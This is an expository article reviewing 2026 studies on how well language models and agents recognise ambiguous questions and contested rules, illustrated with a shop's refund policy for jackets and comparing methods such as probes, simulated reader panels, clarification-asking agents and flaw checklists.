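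A successful probe shows that the information is there in a simple form, but not that the model uses it, and the information may not be about ambiguity. All 142 sentences in the probe test were variants of the telescope sentence. The ambiguous ones mostly mention something to see with, so a probe that only detected telescopes, binoculars and the like at the end of a sentence could do well. The probes failed in the first layer, before the model combines words with their context, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a later layer could represent more fully what a telescope is without representing that the sentence has two readings. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on the telescope sentence and test it on an unrelated one, such as "She fed her cat food".

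The models' attempts to write out the two meanings are another reason for caution. Only two of the four models described the meanings accurately, and only for the original sentences and those with synonyms. Sometimes a model repeated the two meanings of the original sentence after the researchers had changed the words, perhaps because it had memorized a textbook example.

A probe might let a shop decide which cases to escalate by measuring the model's uncertainty without relying on its self-reports. But someone has to train the probe on examples labeled clear or contested, so it can only learn the kinds of ambiguity people have already found.

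### Stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and companies have since released much more capable systems. Two experiments from 2026 include newer models.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business problems with deliberate ambiguities. One problem requires a plan that ensures "all new and under-performing channels are reviewed", which may mean only channels that are both new and underperforming, or all new channels and all underperforming ones. The researchers gave four models definitions and examples of four types of ambiguity and asked which types each problem contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.956 out of 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.922, GPT-5.1 0.878 and DeepSeek 3.2 0.833.

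These scores are less impressive than they look, because choosing at random would score 0.75 on average. Every problem contained exactly three of the four types of ambiguity, and the models had to name exactly three, so they only had to work out which type was missing. A more informative measure, which can be calculated from the scores, is how often a model named all three types correctly. Gemini did so for 26 of the 30 problems, Claude for 23, GPT-5.1 for 19 and DeepSeek for 15, while random choice would average seven or eight. The better models can clearly tell these types apart. But every problem was ambiguous, so the test didn't measure whether the models would mistake a clear problem for an ambiguous one.

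The models had the most trouble with ambiguous wording such as "new and under-performing". They did best on outright conflicts, such as one between a company constitution that forbids addictive features and an investor who demands daily use. Such a conflict is visible in the text, but a reader has to work out the second meaning of "new and under-performing".

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested still newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to answer questions, mostly in Chinese, that required several web searches. The researchers made the questions ambiguous by removing or altering details. For example, one question refers to a city among the top three for beer festivals, which could mean Munich in a worldwide list or Harbin in a Chinese one. The researchers had deleted the nickname that pointed to Harbin.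 At each step a model could search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who would supply the missing detail.

Without a reminder, the models asked far too few questions. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the best overall accuracy, but it asked the right question at only 47 percent of the ambiguous steps it reached. When it asked a question, it was the right one 94 percent of the time. Its errors therefore came mostly from missing ambiguities, whereas false alarms were at least as big a problem for GPT-4o on the pronouns. Qwen3.6-Max's questions were right 95 percent of the time, but it asked only about once in every 14 tasks.

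Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous improved their detection of ambiguity more than their completion of tasks. Tao and colleagues score detection using F1, which is high only if a model asks about most of the ambiguous steps and rarely asks unnecessarily. The reminder raised average F1 from 45 to 65 percent. The share of tasks completed correctly rose only from 29 to 34 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the reminder.

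Each ambiguous step in the experiment had an intended answer, so we can also roughly compare asking with guessing. Nine models reached the same 146 ambiguous steps. Going by the published percentages, Claude Opus 4.7 asked at 46 of them and guessed at the other 100, and 57 of those guesses were right. For seven of the nine models, including Claude, the share of guesses that were right was clearly higher than the share of steps at which the model asked. On these figures alone, settling an ambiguity might seem easier than spotting it.

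That conclusion would go too far. A guess among two or three candidates will often be right by luck, and the models didn't have to justify their guesses. A model may also notice an ambiguity without asking about it. When models searched more than three times and then guessed, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when they searched less. Tao and colleagues suggest that models that kept searching had often already found several candidates and were uncertain, but failed to ask. Another possible explanation is that those steps were harder. The detection score depends only on whether a model asks, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

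Neither of the two newer experiments shows how often a strong model, asked only whether a case is ambiguous, misses ambiguous cases and flags clear ones as ambiguous. Ozturk Birim and colleagues measured recognition separately from asking, but had no clear cases. Tao and colleagues included them, but did not measure recognition separately. Nor does either experiment compare these error rates with how well the same model settles the ambiguous cases and justifies its choice.

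### From pronouns to rules

The ambiguities in these tests also differ from those in a contested rule. Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" usually has one of the films in mind and can say which, so asking them resolves the ambiguity. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, models that searched and then asked for clarification got the step right 93 percent of the time. Asking the customer with the evening jacket wouldn't settle what "unused" means, and none of the experiments tests whether a model can tell that the manager should decide.

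Rival readings are also easier to find in these tests than in rules. A sentence about Matthew and Joshua names both people the pronoun could refer to, so a model only has to consider each of them. In the pre-order case, by contrast, the rule never uses the word "delivery". A model that finds a rival reading of a rule must also judge whether a reasonable person could defend it, a question that hardly arises when a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

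This might suggest that models would do even worse with rules, but models have read many legal disputes about what words mean and may have learned which terms people tend to argue over. They get no such help with a sentence about a sister-in-law moving abroad. Pronoun scores are therefore a poor guide to scores on rules, in either direction.

A shop could test its own agent with two requests that differ only in the delivery date. In the contested pre-order, the customer paid for the jacket on 1 March, received it on 10 April and asked to return it on 15 April. In the other request, the jacket arrived on 4 March, so she is too late whether the 30 days run from payment or from delivery. An agent that flags both requests as unclear, or neither, has not recognized the ambiguity, even if its explanation sounds sensible.

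## Whether judging a rule unclear requires simulating its readers

An agent could pass that test by imagining how various people would read the rule, or by looking for a simpler sign of trouble, such as a word that often causes disputes. If the objection is right that an agent must know the range of reasonable readings to spot an unclear rule, the simpler signs should fail. Some researchers have recently measured disagreement in a panel of simulated readers, while others have used shortcuts that don't list a text's possible meanings.

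### A score built from disagreement

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a policy's ambiguity as how much readers disagree when they apply it to particular cases. Each reader says whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. "Permits" counts as 1 and "prohibits" as 0, while a reader who gives the same answer to both questions counts as one half. If x̄ is the readers' average for a case, the case scores

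4x̄(1 − x̄).

Two verdicts drawn at random from the panel conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄), which is never more than one half. The formula doubles this probability to give a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's score is the average over all the cases.

Suppose ten readers apply the refund rule to three jackets.

| The jacket | Readers who would allow the return | x̄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworn, tags on | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
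| Worn for a season | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn for one evening | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The rule's score is the average, 0.32. If we replace the jacket worn for a season with the pre-ordered one, and one reader in ten thinks of counting the 30 days from delivery, that case scores 0.36. The average then rises to 0.44, although the rule hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only between policies that the same readers applied to the same cases.

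The half marks make cases harder to sort. If the shop asked whether the refund rule lets customers bring dogs into the store, every reader would say that it neither permits nor prohibits this. The average would be 0.5 and the case would get the maximum score of 1, even though the readers all agree. Dong and colleagues count this as ambiguity because no reader can tell what the policy implies. But they also show how to split the score into one part from individual readers' indecision and another from differences between readers. The differences account for none of the score for the dogs and all of the 0.96 for the evening jacket. A shop should decide which cases to refer mainly by looking at the differences.

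### How well simulated readers match people

Testing a rule's clarity on real readers takes many people. Dong and colleagues tested their score on 20 policies about campus speech, which ranged from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real controversies, such as one about a psychology professor who told her class that she "would kill" a football player for his protests during the national anthem. Ten Republicans, ten Independents and ten Democrats judged all the cases under each policy. Each person did this for two policies, so the test required 300 people and 12,000 verdicts.

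To replace them, the researchers had GPT-5 invent people with a stake in campus speech, in opposed pairs such as an administrator and a student activist. A model wrote a paragraph about each person's values and concerns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the cases from that person's point of view. The paragraph was needed because models told only to adopt an identity gave answers that were too similar.

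The simulated readers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the real readers' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the policies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 0.48 means that the simulation put about two of every three pairs of policies in the right order. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 did much worse, and so did a version that asked it to imagine plausible scenarios and consider how far people with diverse views might disagree. Farnsworth and colleagues' law students gave less biased answers when they thought about ordinary readers, but a similar question helped the model little.

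The best evidence for the objection is that the model did better when it worked through the cases one reader at a time. A description of that exercise was much less effective than doing it.

But the evidence is thin. With only 20 policies, a standard approximation puts the true correlation anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.76, and Dong and colleagues compared their simulation with people only on campus speech. They also gave the simulated readers the same hand-picked controversies as the real ones, so the result only concerns whether simulated readers disagree about the same policies as people do once somebody has supplied good test cases. A shop that hadn't thought of pre-orders couldn't supply a test case about them. The study also compared whole policies, while an agent has to compare requests under a single policy.

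### Rules that sound clearer than they are

Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies on which asking directly should fail. They modeled it on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic and created two groups of simulated readers with different outlooks. Ten of the policies sound vague, but both groups apply them to the test cases the same way. The other ten sound precise but depend on terms that the groups understand differently.

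The same contrast could arise in a shop. "Bring things back as lovely as we sold them" sounds vaguer than the refund rule, but readers would not disagree about how to apply it if every returned jacket were either spotless or in rags. They would constantly disagree about the plain word "unused" if most customers had worn their jackets once.

The simulated readers ranked the ten agreed policies as the ten least ambiguous. The direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order, even when the prompt told the model to think about disagreement. A model that answers directly seems to judge ambiguity by how a policy sounds.

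The test heavily favors the simulation, however. The researchers had written readers who would disagree about exactly those terms, while the model that rated the policies directly had to guess who the readers were. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test set to expose the direct method's weaknesses, and that someone could design another set on which their own method would fail. The test shows that rating rules directly can fail very badly, but not how often real rules resemble the ones tested.

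### When the whole panel makes the same choice

In a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, He and colleagues used models as readers without giving them personalities. For two of the 56 rules, the five models failed to agree in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of these rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

They also tested whether the models favor narrow or broad readings. They told each model to read a rule narrowly and then broadly, picked out the conversations where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, and checked which reading the model had followed without such instructions. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average. For a rule about minimizing existential risks, they leaned entirely toward it.

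This matters for escalation because a panel can be unanimous about such a rule while a reasonable narrow reading gives the opposite verdict. The models could apply the narrow reading when told to, but they didn't adopt it unprompted. Such a panel has the same weakness as the best-contrary-hypothesis test, which misses the delivery reading if nobody has included rules based on delivery.

A panel can also find disagreement where people would see none. In another experiment, He and colleagues simulated 12 interpreters by giving one model 12 instructions adapted from legal canons, then had a second model reword rules to reduce the disagreement among them.

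| Original requirement for a response | Reworded requirement | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture", slavery and similar treatment | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The conversations came from a general collection of chats, so presumably few involved torture. A reply that gives a soup recipe arguably doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, but it clearly doesn't "promote or condone" it. Some of the original disagreement was probably about whether the rule applied to an irrelevant conversation, much like the question about dogs in the store. The other rewording doesn't look clearer to a human reader than the original. Seven people checked whether the new versions had changed the rules'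 meaning, but He and colleagues did not test whether people disagreed about them less. The rewording process also aimed to reduce disagreement in the same model that supplied the final scores, so the improvement may be limited to that model.

Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations of legal texts in English are unstable and differ from human judgments. If a model changes its verdict for reasons unrelated to the rule, a panel of readers simulated with it will show disagreement that reasonable readers don't have.

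Adding readers doesn't fix these problems. On the campus policies, rankings from ten simulated readers and ten cases had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from all 30 readers and 20 cases. As Dong and colleagues point out for a similar check, this shows that the ranking is stable within the pool, but not that the pool covers everyone.

### A checklist that predicts disputes

The evidence against the objection comes from methods that don't use a panel. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall and Paschal (2026) studied prediction markets, where people bet on future events and written rules determine which bets win. They collected 10,000 of these rules from Kalshi and Polymarket, along with records of which contracts ended in a dispute.

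With help from the model Claude, the researchers wrote a checklist of ten common flaws, such as failing to name a source that settles the question. GPT-4.1 graded contracts from 0 to 3 on each flaw, and a program trained on real disputes combined the grades into a prediction. The program's AUC was about 0.75 on contracts outside its training data.

AUC, or AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed contract has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The program picked out the disputed contract from such a pair about three times in four. Contracts it graded worst were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those it graded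 best.

The most informative flaws were a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or thing counts, and the lack of a named source. A reader can check for these without listing the possible readings. Hall and Paschal's article opens with the cotton contract from *Raffles*. A reader who has never heard of a second *Peerless* can still notice that the contract identifies the ship only by name, without a sailing date. A reader using the checklist can therefore catch an ambiguity that nobody has thought of, but would also flag every harmless contract that names a ship in the same way.

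This counts strongly against the claim that spotting an unclear text requires knowing its readings. But the method still depends partly on readers. The researchers read many contracts to write the checklist, and the program learned which flaws matter from a record of real people's disputes, which a new shop doesn't have. The first version of the instructions also listed particular institutions, such as the Federal Reserve and FIFA, as examples of good sources. GPT-4.1 focused on those names and failed to recognize similar institutions in other fields until the researchers replaced the examples with general guidance.

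The figure of 0.75 is also an imperfect measure of how well the program recognizes unclear rules. GPT-4.1 may have already known about some of the disputes, so Hall and Paschal plan to grade contracts whose outcome is still open. They add that some events may be both hard to judge and hard to write rules for, in which case the wording did not cause the dispute. And an unclear contract causes no dispute if events fall well inside its clear part, so the program gets no credit for spotting the flaw.

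### Changing words without interpreting them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, look for questions that become unstable under tiny changes. A common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model rephrase a question several times and see whether the answers differ. Chen and colleagues argue that rephrasing can remove the ambiguity, because a model has to understand a question to rephrase it and may settle on one meaning as it does so. For example, it might turn "Can I return an unused jacket?" into "Can I return a jacket I've never worn?" The answers would then agree because the new wording keeps only one reading of the original question.

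A program therefore alters the question mechanically, by swapping a word for a dictionary synonym, turning "who" into "which person", or adding an opening such as "Hey so". The model answers the original question five times and each altered version once, and a second model judges whether the answers agree. The more the answers differ, the more likely the question is to be ambiguous. Another version of the method looks inside the model to find the words that most affect its answer, and changes only those.

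The researchers tried this on four sets of questions, two about text and two about pictures, with models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 when they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous.

The averages overstate how well the method would work on written rules, because its best results were on pictures. On the two sets of text questions alone, its averages were between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for asking the model directly. With one model on one of these sets, the mechanical changes scored 0.501, no better than guessing. Each question in that set came with a long Wikipedia passage, which Chen and colleagues suggest led the model to stick to one reading. Su and Cardie's models also usually called fewer questions ambiguous when given such passages.

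Some evidence supports their claim about rephrasing. On one set of picture questions, small changes gave an AUROC of 0.708, while a model's paraphrases gave 0.637, slightly below the 0.644 for sampling answers to the unchanged question. When a model instead of a program applied the mechanical rules, AUROC fell in all four comparisons, but the drops were small (between 0.01 and 0.04) and came from two small models. The mechanical method still involves some interpretation, because it takes its synonyms from a word's most common sense.

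The method also depends on the model to supply the readings. The program that changes the words ignores their meaning, but the model has to interpret each version to answer it. If it interprets every version the same way, the method misses the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues found such cases among the method's errors on the question set where it did best. It missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions, and 69 of these produced at most two different answers, apparently because the model had settled on one obvious object in the picture. It also flagged 46 of 180 clear questions. Of these, 22 asked the model to count something, so the answers probably varied because it counted badly.

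### Different answers and conflicting answers

Variety in a model's answers is an unreliable sign of ambiguity, partly because some of the answers may be wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that an unambiguous question can have several correct answers. Asked where the Colosseum is, a model may correctly answer "Rome", "Italy" or "Europe". The question "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because the answers "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" can't both be right unless "Georgia" has two meanings. But a model that has learned only about the country will answer "Tbilisi" every time, so an ambiguous question can also produce no variety.

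Lee and colleagues therefore test whether answers conflict. A language model lists possible answers to a question, a smaller model judges whether each pair is compatible, and a trained classifier uses the pattern of those judgments to decide whether the question is ambiguous. On factual questions, the F1 for detecting ambiguity was 59 or 61 percent, depending on the language model. Flagging every question would have scored about 50 percent. With the stronger language model, a standard measure of variety among the answers did no better than flagging every question, because it flagged nearly all of them.

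Part of this problem doesn't arise with rules. "Refund" and "no refund" always conflict, so an agent that compares verdicts can't make the mistake about the Colosseum, but it can still take its own errors for competing readings of the rule.

Surface cues looked much more successful in the same study, where a small classifier given only the question flagged fragments such as "what is the" with an F1 above 99 percent. Scores were between 62 and 66 percent for well-formed questions that are ambiguous only to someone who knows the facts, such as the one about Georgia, even though the language model had access to relevant documents for many of them. The evening jacket and pre-order requests are more like the question about Georgia, since neither looks defective.

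Even the 99 percent score is less informative than it seems. All 1,512 fragments came from a log of web searches, which supplied only 99 other questions, so a classifier that only recognized web searches would have scored about 97 percent. A similar problem may affect a more surprising result from Lee and colleagues. When they stopped their detector from comparing answers and let it see only the question, its F1 for ambiguous questions fell only from 89 to 88 percent. This suggests that the detector gets most of its information from the wording, but one of their sources contained mostly ambiguous questions and another almost none, so the detector may have learned to tell the sources apart.

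### How much accuracy the shortcuts give up

An AUROC is easier to judge when converted into an amount of work. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 requests are contested and the shop wants to catch 400 of them. If the scores of contested and clear requests follow bell curves of equal width, the manager would have to review roughly the following numbers of clear requests.

| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | Clear requests referred, out of 9,500 |
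|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | guessing | 7,600 |
| 0.58 | asking directly, best average in Chen and colleagues' test | 6,800 |
| 0.64 | small wording changes, best average in the same test | 6,000 |
| 0.75 | checklist for prediction markets | 4,300 |
| 0.93 | needed for a false alarm rate of 10 percent | 950 |

The figures for wording changes and for the checklist come from different kinds of text, so they don't show which method would work better in a shop. Neither method is nearly as accurate as a busy manager would want. These shortcuts work well enough to refute the claim that recognizing an unclear rule always requires surveying its readings, but they aren't accurate enough to sort requests on their own when contested ones are rare.

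Simulated readers clearly did better than a direct question on campus speech, but none of these experiments compares them with a checklist on the same rules, so it is unclear whether they are worth the resources they use. Their correlation of 0.48 with real readers is too low to treat agreement among all the simulated readers as proof that a request is clear. They probably reproduce disagreements that follow from familiar differences in values, such as those between an administrator and an activist, better than disagreements that depend on an overlooked fact, because two people with opposite politics can both forget that the jacket arrived 40 days after the customer paid for it.

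A checklist may do better there, though it grades rules, not requests. That matters little in a prediction market, where each contract concerns a single event. A returns policy covers thousands of orders, and the agent can't tell from a bad grade for "purchase" which of them to refer. But the shop needs to find that flaw only once. If the checklist includes checking that every time limit has a definite starting date, the shop will notice before the first pre-order arrives that "purchase" doesn't supply one. It can then rewrite the rule or have the agent check each request against both possible starting dates.
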